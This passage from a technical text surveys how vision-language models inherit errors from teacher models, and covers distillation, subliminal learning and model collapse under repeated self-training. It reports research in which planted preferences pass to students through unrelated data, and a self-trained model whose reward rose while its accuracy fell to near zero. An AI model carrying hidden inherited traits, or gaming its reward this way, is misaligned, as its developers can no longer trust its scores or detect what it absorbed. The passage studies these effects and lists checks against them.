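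LLaVA's data may well be worse, since its teacher never saw the images. *HalluciDoctor* (2023) checked that data and a smaller set made for MiniGPT-4, another early VLM. It used one model to look for the objects and another to judge their attributes and relations, and found several kinds of hallucination in both sets. The checking models also make mistakes, so these results are better evidence that the errors exist than of how common they are.

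A weak teacher is much less reliable. In *HalluWord* (2026), a dataset for detecting hallucinations word by word, 57% of 13,809 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B contained at least one hallucinated word. A student trained on these answers without filtering would learn mostly from flawed examples.

As with preference labels, a teacher's consistent mistakes do more harm than the same number of random ones.

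A detail that a VLM invents can become useful training data. *See Different, Think Better* (2025) describes a process in which a language model writes questions from a VLM's description of an image. If the description wrongly mentions trees, the language model tends to write a question such as "Are there trees in the field?" A second VLM then answers from the image, and other models check the answer. If the checks work, the false detail becomes a training example with the correct answer "no".

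### Repairs with human-labelled questions

Sun and colleagues tried to dilute the errors in LLaVA's data by adding examples labelled by people. They combined 98,000 LLaVA conversations with 83,000 yes/no questions from VQA v2.0, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 23,000 captions from Flickr30k that give the locations of objects. The model trained on this mixture is called LLaVA-SFT+. The table shows results for models with 7 billion weights.

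| Added to LLaVA's data | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.0 | 1.3 | 76.0 | 38.7 |
| VQA v2.0 | 30.4 | 2.0 | 82.0 | 42.9 |
| A-OKVQA | 34.7 | 1.1 | 79.8 | 48.5 |
| Flickr30k | 46.6 | 1.5 | 77.6 | 37.8 |
| All three | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 52.1 |

Together, the three sets improved every score. The largest gains partly reflect similar question formats, since POPE uses yes/no questions like those in VQA v2.0 and MMBench uses multiple-choice questions like those in A-OKVQA. For the model with 13 billion weights, the LLaVA-Bench score rose only from 84.9 to 85.2.

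It is unclear why adding any one of the three datasets alone makes the LLaVA-Bench score collapse, or why adding all three together prevents this. One-word answers could explain the collapse for VQA v2.0, but the Flickr30k captions are longer, and A-OKVQA made up only a seventh of its mixture. A team that copies this repair should test how the model converses after each change to the mixture.

RLHF-V argues that existing instruction data are hard to correct, so it fine-tunes its base model on VQA v2.0 afterwards. This made hallucinations less common overall but didn't reduce errors about objects. Most of the benefit seems to have been in getting numbers right. The share of answers with a wrong number fell from 26.0% to 17.1%, while position errors stayed at about 17%. VQA v2.0 has many counting questions, but a model can't learn from its short answers how to describe a whole room without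 mentioning furniture that isn't there.

### Distillation on the student's own answers

On-policy distillation, now a common stage of post-training, gives the student the practice in continuing from its own mistakes that SFT lacks. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual loss is

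L = (1/n) · Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) · log[p(w) / q(w)]

Here n is the number of tokens the student wrote, and pₜ and qₜ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at position t, given the same image, request and earlier tokens. The second sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different.

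Suppose the student is asked what the man is ironing on and writes a two-token answer, "yellow boat". To keep the sums short, suppose also that only two tokens are possible at each position.

| Position | Student | Teacher | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow 0.9, red 0.1 | yellow 0.9, red 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | taxi 0.4, boat 0.6 | taxi 0.9, boat 0.1 | 0.75 |

The loss is the average, 0.38, and all of it comes from the second word. If training brings the student to 0.7 for "taxi" and 0.3 for "boat", the divergence at that word falls to 0.15. Unlike SFT, this method gives the student a training signal that "boat" is a mistake. It also doesn't penalize harmless synonyms such as "cab" when the teacher gives them a high probability too.

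The method needs the teacher's probabilities over the same vocabulary, so the teacher is usually a larger open-weight model from the student's family. The teacher also has to process every new answer during training, whereas a team produces a set of written demonstrations only once.

For the smaller Qwen3-VL models, Alibaba's developers first fine-tuned the student on teachers' answers and then used on-policy distillation. Both phases used only text and trained only the language model, yet the developers report significant improvements in reasoning on multimodal tasks as well as text. This is plausible because once a model has read the numbers off a chart, the rest is often ordinary arithmetic. Training on text can't make it read the chart more accurately, though. *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) criticises the approach for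 neglecting the student's use of images.

### Answers that never finish

A teacher model guides a student well only if it can continue competently from what the student has written. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when it can't. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL taught a 2-billion-parameter one, either by on-policy distillation or by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations with the correct final answer.

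On-policy distillation and SFT performed similarly on questions about charts, where the teacher finished 99% of its solutions. With 300 training questions, on-policy distillation reached 82.6% accuracy and SFT reached 79.9%, but choosing a better training length for SFT cut the gap to about one point. With 3,000 questions, SFT was ahead by 1.5 points.

On geometry problems, the teacher finished only 78% of its solutions within the 1,536-token limit. The table shows the results with 900 training problems.

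| Model | Correct | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 36.6% | 65% |
| On-policy distillation | 40.2% | 63% |
| SFT on correct demonstrations | 48.1% | 76% |
| SFT on finished demonstrations, right or wrong | 47.3% | 74% |
| SFT on all demonstrations | about 44% | 69% |
| SFT on correct demonstrations, then on-policy distillation | 42.2% | 62% |
| Teacher | 57.0% | 78% |

On-policy distillation scored 7.9 points lower than SFT that used only correct demonstrations, and 6.6 of those points came from problems that only one of the two students finished. When applied after SFT, distillation also undid what SFT had taught, lowering the share of finished answers from 76% to 62%. Training on all finished demonstrations worked almost as well as training on only the correct ones, so much of the benefit of filtering came from removing solutions that never ended.

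To find out why, Yang and colleagues had the teacher continue the student's unfinished answers from the point where the student had run out of tokens. Even with 512 more tokens, the teacher reached a conclusion in only 3% of cases. Its probability of stopping stayed below 0.1% throughout these answers, compared with 98% at the end of a finished answer. At those positions, then, the student is trained to match a model that doesn't stop either. In a similar test, the teacher did worse when it was told the correct answer, perhaps because it went back to recheck the earlier steps.

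Hard problems could cause both models to run on, so the overlap alone doesn't prove that the student learned this from the teacher. The student also lost a skill it already had, which is stronger evidence because only the on-policy training came in between. Five variations of the method, including one that ignored unfinished answers, failed to fix the problem. All these results come from one model family and two tasks.

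### Language habits and use of the image

A teacher's probabilities depend on both the image and the language patterns it has learned. Yoon and colleagues separate the two by running the teacher twice at each position, with and without the image. Suppose the student has written "The man is ironing on a". Without the image, the teacher might give "table" a probability of 0.5 and "taxi" 0.01, which reflects language patterns. With the image, it might give them 0.02 and 0.9, and the change reflects what the image adds.

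They then compared the adjustment that would bring the student's language habits closer to the teacher's with the one that would bring its use of the image closer. For the words that depended most on the image, the two adjustments were about 92° apart. At 90°, a small step towards the teacher's language habits does nothing to improve the match in image use. Ordinary on-policy distillation moves the student in a direction roughly halfway between the two.

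Giving the visual part more weight raised the average score on seven reasoning tests from 43.7 to 46.1 for a student with 2 billion parameters, and from 56.6 to 58.1 for one with 4 billion. Giving the language part more weight lowered scores. Too much visual weight weakens the match with the teacher's language, so the method includes a small correction to preserve that match.

A teacher can see details in an image that its student can't. In an example from *Distill What the Student Can See* (Xue, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the teacher reads an angle as 65° and the student reads it as 55°. This is the same problem as with the tiny clock, except that the student is now learning to match probabilities. A target halfway between the student's and teacher's probabilities gave better results on geometry questions than the teacher's full probabilities (57.0 against 55.3). Ordinary on-policy distillation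 on geometry problems also lowered the student's score on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge, from 43.9 to 41.7. The paper's own method, which keeps only the corrections that fit the way the student's output responds to changes in the image, raised the MMMU score to 44.7.

A student may give the same answer as its teacher but reach it differently. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) test this with pairs of images that differ only in the detail that decides the answer, so a model that relies on the rest of the scene will get one of them wrong. A Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights scored 47.6 on pair accuracy before training and 49.5 after ordinary on-policy distillation. When the teacher was instead a copy of the student that had been given a hint about the answer, the score rose to 60.6. Also training the student to match how the teacher's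 probabilities change between the two images raised it to 65.8.

### Traits in data that look unrelated

Filtering can only remove faults that show in the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pass on a preference through unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning. In their experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal more often.

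The effect depends on teacher and student having the same base model, meaning that both started from the same weights. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, explain why with a short calculation. Let d be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and δ the change that training on the numbers makes in the student. The squared distance between the two models then changes by

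|δ|² − 2 · (δ · d)

If d has length 1, δ has length 0.1 and the component of δ along d is a fifth of δ's length, the squared distance between student and teacher changes by 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. The student has moved closer to the teacher as a whole, which includes the preference. If the two had different base models, the same direction would not have this meaning. The calculation doesn't guarantee that δ points the right way, so this has to be tested by experiment.

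Hatami and colleagues showed the effect with images in models of 2 to 7 billion weights. They trained a teacher to choose one animal, such as the otter, whenever it saw two pictures. The teacher then counted the geometric shapes in drawings and wrote eight numbers from a range set by the count. For four shapes, the numbers had to lie between 25 and 49. The researchers discarded every example with a wrong count or an invalid number and trained a student on the rest.

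When the students later chose among pictures of six animals, they picked the teacher's favourite up to about 10 percentage points more often than control students, whose teacher had no trained preference. The size of the effect varied with the animal, the model and how the teacher sampled its numbers. The students also inherited preferences about faces, such as for people with beards, and used some of the teacher's wording when explaining their choices.

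Amjith and colleagues trained students only on number sequences. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated pictures shifted towards the teacher's topic. But the students mostly picked up the topic, not the teacher's opinion of it. When asked what animal they loved, students named a cat in 39% of their answers if their teacher hated cats and in 42% if it loved them, compared with 8% for the original model.

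Both studies planted the trait on purpose, so they don't show how often ordinary training data carry such a trait by accident. A 2-billion-parameter student and its 8-billion-parameter teacher probably don't count as sharing a base model, even if they belong to the same model family. The risk of passing on a trait is greater when a developer trains a fresh copy of a model on answers from a fine-tuned version of it.

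### Can a student surpass its teacher?

A student trained with plain on-policy distillation seems unable to outperform its teacher, because the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. This limit applies much less to the other methods.

LLaVA is an obvious counterexample, since it learned to answer questions about photographs from a teacher that couldn't see them.

Filtering can make a student more reliable than its teacher at something the teacher does only some of the time, if the filter can recognise it. Filtering can't supply correct solutions to problems the teacher never solves. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit on geometry answers to 4,096 tokens, the student trained on correct demonstrations finished 90% of its answers and the teacher finished 84%. The student had never seen an unfinished solution in training. Its accuracy, at about 52%, was still lower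 than the teacher's had been with the shorter limit.

When questions have known answers, a student can be scored against an answer key instead of its teacher's output. Yoon and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 47,000 such questions. Reinforcement learning without a teacher raised its average score from 31.3 to 44.8, slightly above the 43.7 it reached through distillation from a model four times its size. Combining reinforcement learning with their version of distillation gave 47.2. The teacher scored 61.4, so the student was probably limited by its own size. An answer key would not limit a larger student to the teacher's level.

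Several teachers can help when they are good at different things. In *LEGO-OPD*, Shin, Chang and Ye (2026) take language habits from a text-only model and the use of the image from a VLM. Each token's target probability is proportional to

q_text(w) · [q_VLM(w, with image) / q_VLM(w, without image)]^α

where α sets how much the image counts. Suppose the text-only model gives "taxi" 0.3 and "boat" 0.7, and the image raises the VLM's probability for "taxi" from 0.5 to 0.9. With α = 1, the products are 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the target for "taxi" is 0.79. The resulting students did better than those from the other distillation methods tested, on problems both with and without images. This shows that the combination is a better teacher for a small model, which is a weaker result than a student that beats both of its teachers.

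### Signs of inheritance

A team can look for inherited behaviour in several ways:

- Compare wrong answers. If student and teacher choose the same wrong option more often than the student and an unrelated model of similar accuracy, the student has probably copied some of the teacher's errors.
- Test the student separately on problems where the teacher fails. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, on-policy distillation lowered the share of finished answers from 35% to 20% on the geometry problems that the teacher left unfinished. On the other problems, it rose slightly, from 73% to 75%.
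- Count the answers that run to the token limit, and report them separately from wrong answers.
- Blur or cover the detail that a question asks about. A student that still names an hour or a colour with confidence has learned to guess.
- Edit that detail so that the correct answer changes. If the student's answer stays the same, it is relying on something else.
- Search the student's answers for the teacher's favourite phrases, such as the "intensity in his eyes" that appeared in captions from the model trained on GPT-4V's.
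- Train a control student on the same images and requests with another teacher's answers, then compare the two on subjects that the training data don't mention. This is the only check listed here that is designed to reveal subliminal learning, and it works only for traits that someone thinks to test.

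## Repeated training on model outputs

If each student model generates the training data for its successor, a small error can grow from one generation to the next. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues named the resulting degradation "model collapse".

Learning once from a stronger model differs from training in a closed loop, where no new information about the world comes in and each generation adds its own errors to those it inherited. LLaVA picked up some of GPT-4's mistakes, but it also gained skills it had lacked, and GPT-4 never trained on LLaVA's answers.

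### A bell curve that loses its edges

The simplest example of collapse needs no neural network. Draw 100 numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its mean is the sample's average, and its variance is the average squared distance from that average. Any sample lies a little closer to its own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance tends to be too small:

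expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) · old variance

With n = 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

Rare cases disappear first. On the original curve, about 1 number in 370 lies more than 3 away from the centre. On a curve with 37% of the variance, roughly one in a million does. Numbers more than 1 away become only about three times less common. In a collection of photographs and captions, the rare cases would be scenes such as a man ironing on a taxi.

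Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, plotted 25 such sequences. The spread shrank towards zero in every one, each around a different mean. They estimated the variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps its expected value constant but doesn't prevent collapse. Each step multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves 75% of the original. A few sequences with a large variance keep the average up while the variance of a typical sequence shrinks.

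The number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, n. A word's survival depends mostly on how often it appears in the original text. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that appears once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, and one that appears ten times has about an 82% chance.

Real models can get worse much sooner than this suggests. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that variance usually vanishes too slowly to matter in practice, while the quality and variety of generated images fall quickly. They trained an image generator on 32,768 small photographs, then repeatedly retrained it on its own output. At first it produced new images, but after several rounds it could only copy the ones it had trained on.

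### Replacing old data or adding to it

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved that collapse is unavoidable when a simple next-word model trains only on its predecessor's output. Eventually the model gives one word all the probability. Each round multiplies the chance that two sampled words differ by 1 − 1/n, the same factor as for the bell curve's variance. Training on the output of the last few models instead of only the latest delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

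Keeping enough of the original data in every round avoids this outcome. Seddik and colleagues can guarantee that later models stay close to the first one only when the training data contains far less synthetic than real data. This bound is conservative, so larger shares of synthetic data may also be safe.

Many early experiments replaced the whole dataset each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with adding each new batch to the existing data, using small language models trained on simple stories. The error on test stories rose each round when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

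They also calculated the error for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. In the table, 1 is the expected error after fitting the real data once. The middle column describes a dataset that grows every round but contains only the latest model's output.

| Rounds | Replace | Growing, all synthetic | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
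| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

When new data replace the old, every round adds a full unit of error to what the model inherited. When data accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the dataset, so its noise moves the fitted line a tenth as far and adds 1/100 to the squared error. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The middle column adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … instead, which has no upper limit. A larger dataset therefore isn't enough if the real data are gone.

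Accumulation doesn't remove all the damage. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on faces, the error still rose slowly with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared. Even in the regression, the final error is 64% higher than with the real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) explains that all the synthetic samples derive from the same real ones, so they can't add information.

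Synthetic data can help if new real data arrive each round and the old real data are no longer available, because the previous model's output preserves some information from the old data. He, Xu and Cheng find that with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. For estimating an average, this weight eventually gives a squared error 38% lower than using only the newest real data.

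### BLIP-2 trained on its own captions

Each of these results concerns only one kind of data: numbers, text or images. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, tested the VLM BLIP-2. They had it caption 1,000 COCO photographs, trained it on the photographs with those captions, and repeated this for ten generations. Each generation had 2,000 training steps of 16 examples each, or about 32 passes over the same 1,000 examples.

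They trained two other versions of BLIP-2 for comparison. One trained on COCO's human captions. The other trained repeatedly on captions that the original BLIP-2 had written, so it never trained on its own captions.

Text-only models in earlier studies lost vocabulary as they collapsed, but BLIP-2's vocabulary grew. By the tenth generation, its captions for the test images used about 200 more distinct tokens than captions from the version trained on human captions, and about 100 more than captions from the version with the fixed teacher. Its uncertainty about the next token also rose sharply, and its captions became more varied. Hu and colleagues suggest that the variety of the photographs makes the text more varied. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

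Two measures of caption quality improved at first and then declined. CLIP's score for how well captions match images peaked at the third generation, and CIDEr, which compares wording with human captions, peaked at the fifth. Meanwhile the captions became less grammatical. CLIP's score hardly reflects grammar because it depends mainly on objects and their properties, so a developer who tracked only that score would have seen improvement through the third generation and missed the worsening grammar.

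Hu and colleagues also tried several changes to the loop. The table gives BLEU-4 after ten generations. This score measures how many four-word sequences a caption shares with human captions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training data in each generation | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| BLIP-2's own captions | 0.017 |
| Own captions, with images redrawn by a frozen image generator | 0.032 |
| Own captions, with images redrawn by a generator that also retrains | 0.009 |
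| Captions from the original BLIP-2 only | 0.039 |
| Own captions mixed with those of MiniCPM, another frozen VLM | 0.071 |

Hu and colleagues call the method in the second row relabelling. Stable Diffusion, which had learned from human data and was kept frozen, generated a new image for each caption so that image and caption matched better. The third row suggests that retraining both models makes things worse, since neither stays fixed to correct the other.

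The differences between the first three rows are uncertain, because all the scores are very low and the first two overlap within their reported spreads of ±0.012 and ±0.018. BLIP-2's captions were also much longer than COCO's from the start, which lowers a score based on matching COCO's wording. In the reverse experiment, which gives clearer evidence, Hu and colleagues retrained the image generator on its own pictures and measured how far these differed from real ones, with lower scores being better. The score was 253 for the generator alone, 223 when a frozen VLM rewrote the captions and 313 when both models were retrained.

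The experiment shows that a VLM can collapse in a different way from a text-only model, but not how quickly a current assistant would collapse. BLIP-2 dates from 2023, and the experiment used only 1,000 images and one task, captioning. Repeating the same examples so many times also caused overfitting, even in the version trained on human captions. None of the measures counts hallucinations.

### How close real training comes to a closed loop

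New VLMs do train on data from their predecessors. The original Molmo wrote frame captions for Molmo2, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged answers during the training of Qwen3-VL. But unlike the loops above, this training uses mostly real photographs and documents, so each generation can still learn from things its predecessor didn't describe. Developers also filter the answers, use checkable questions and often bring in a stronger or different teacher.

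Training sets also tend to grow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that those for Meta's Llama text models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. This suggests that developers add to their old data more than they replace it, but the totals don't show how much of the old human text remains.

Rewriting captions comes closer to the risky case. If a developer has the previous model rewrite every web caption and discards the originals, the next model is still trained on images of unusual objects but isn't taught to mention them. Keeping the original captions alongside the new ones would be an easy precaution.

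Model-written text also enters training sets by accident. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse give no way to tell whether an unlabelled dataset is contaminated. It is therefore hard to say how many generations of model output a current dataset contains.

### VLMs that write their own questions

In self-improvement, the closest thing to a deliberate closed loop, a VLM generates questions about unlabelled images and trains on its own answers. *VisPlay* (2025) uses two copies of the same model, one to write questions and one to answer them, and takes the most common of several sampled answers as the label. The average score of a Qwen2.5-VL model with 3 billion weights rose from 30.6 to 44.2 in the first round and reached 47.3 by the third.

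Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers can improve it if it is usually right. Suppose a VLM counts seven boats in six of ten attempts and gives other numbers in the rest. Training on the majority answer makes the model say seven more often, which helps if seven is correct but reinforces the mistake if there are eight boats. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

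In an extreme case from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a text-only model trained this way ended up answering "1" to almost every question. Its reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose answer was 1. This decline is faster than the bell curve's gradual loss because training rewards agreement, whether or not the answer is correct.

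The questions can also get worse. *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewards the asking model for questions to which the answering model gives inconsistent answers, since these should be neither too easy nor too hard. But meaningless questions also get inconsistent answers. Without a check, the questions drifted towards a few types, such as counting, and eventually fewer than 10% were valid and correctly labelled.

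Their solution, RISE, has the current answering model check whether each question makes sense and whether the majority answer is acceptable. It also rewards questions of neglected types. The table shows average scores on seven tests for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which started at 48.2. "Fast" and "slow" refer to how often training switches between the two copies.

| Version | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps |
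|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no check | 49.6 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| Fast, no check | 50.4 | 50.4 | 44.9 |
| Fast, with check | 50.6 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Full RISE | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.3 |

Fast switching without a check gave a quick gain and then left the model worse than at the start. Full RISE was still improving when the experiment ended, but about three-quarters of its gain came in the first 20 steps. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 4.0 points in 60 steps and showed less sign of slowing. Surprisingly, a model can usefully check its own labels, perhaps because judging whether a question makes sense is easier than answering it. The check could still drift with the model over a longer run.

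*EVE* (Heng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids labels made by the model itself. One copy of the model writes a program that edits a photograph in four ways, for example by rotating it through four different angles. A second copy sees the original, the code and one edited version, and has to pick the edit used, in this case the angle. Running the program determines the correct answer, so no vote is needed.

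Qwen3-VL-8B started with an average of 66.5 on eight tests. EVE raised it to 67.5, 68.2, 68.4 and 68.7 over four rounds, and a fifth round left it at 68.7. On the same model, VisPlay scored 67.6, 67.5 and 67.7 over three rounds. Exact answers therefore delayed the plateau but didn't prevent it, and EVE led by 0.7 points after three rounds. EVE can check an answer about how far its program rotated a photograph, but not one about whether the photograph shows strawberry yogurt, so it can't check most of what an assistant has to describe.

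Text-only models show a similar pattern. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model on its own filtered rewrites of mathematical proofs and found that most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds. In *Better, Faster* (2026), two standard self-training methods improved a small model's medical answers and then made them worse within five rounds. One explanation is that the model soon learns to do reliably what it could already do sometimes, and then gains little from more training on its own data.

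### Safeguards, starting with the best supported

1. Keep the original human data in every round, and add synthetic data to them instead of replacing them. Both proofs and experiments with several kinds of model support this.
2. Collect new real data. The mathematical case is strong, and new photographs also show things that no earlier model has described.
3. Check labels against something outside the model, such as a program or a known answer. EVE's comparison with VisPlay supports this for tasks where such a check exists. Where it doesn't, RISE's results suggest that even a check by the model itself is better than none.
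4. Test every generation on human-labelled questions kept out of the loop, and go back to an earlier version if scores fall. In the RISE experiment without a check, stopping after 20 steps would have avoided the whole loss. The tests should cover fluency as well as agreement with the image.
5. Keep at least one model frozen. Hu and colleagues' results favour this, but mainly for image generation. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) uses the same idea by having the original VLM rewrite and filter the questions in every round.
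6. Use varied sources. Mixing in another VLM's captions gave the best BLEU-4 score in the BLIP-2 experiment, and Shi and colleagues slowed the decline of their image generators by selecting more varied training images.
7. Consider changing the loss if other measures aren't enough. Language models tend to be especially confident about text they wrote themselves. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, therefore ignore tokens to which the model already gives a very high probability. Their text models tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing, but the method still needs testing on VLMs.
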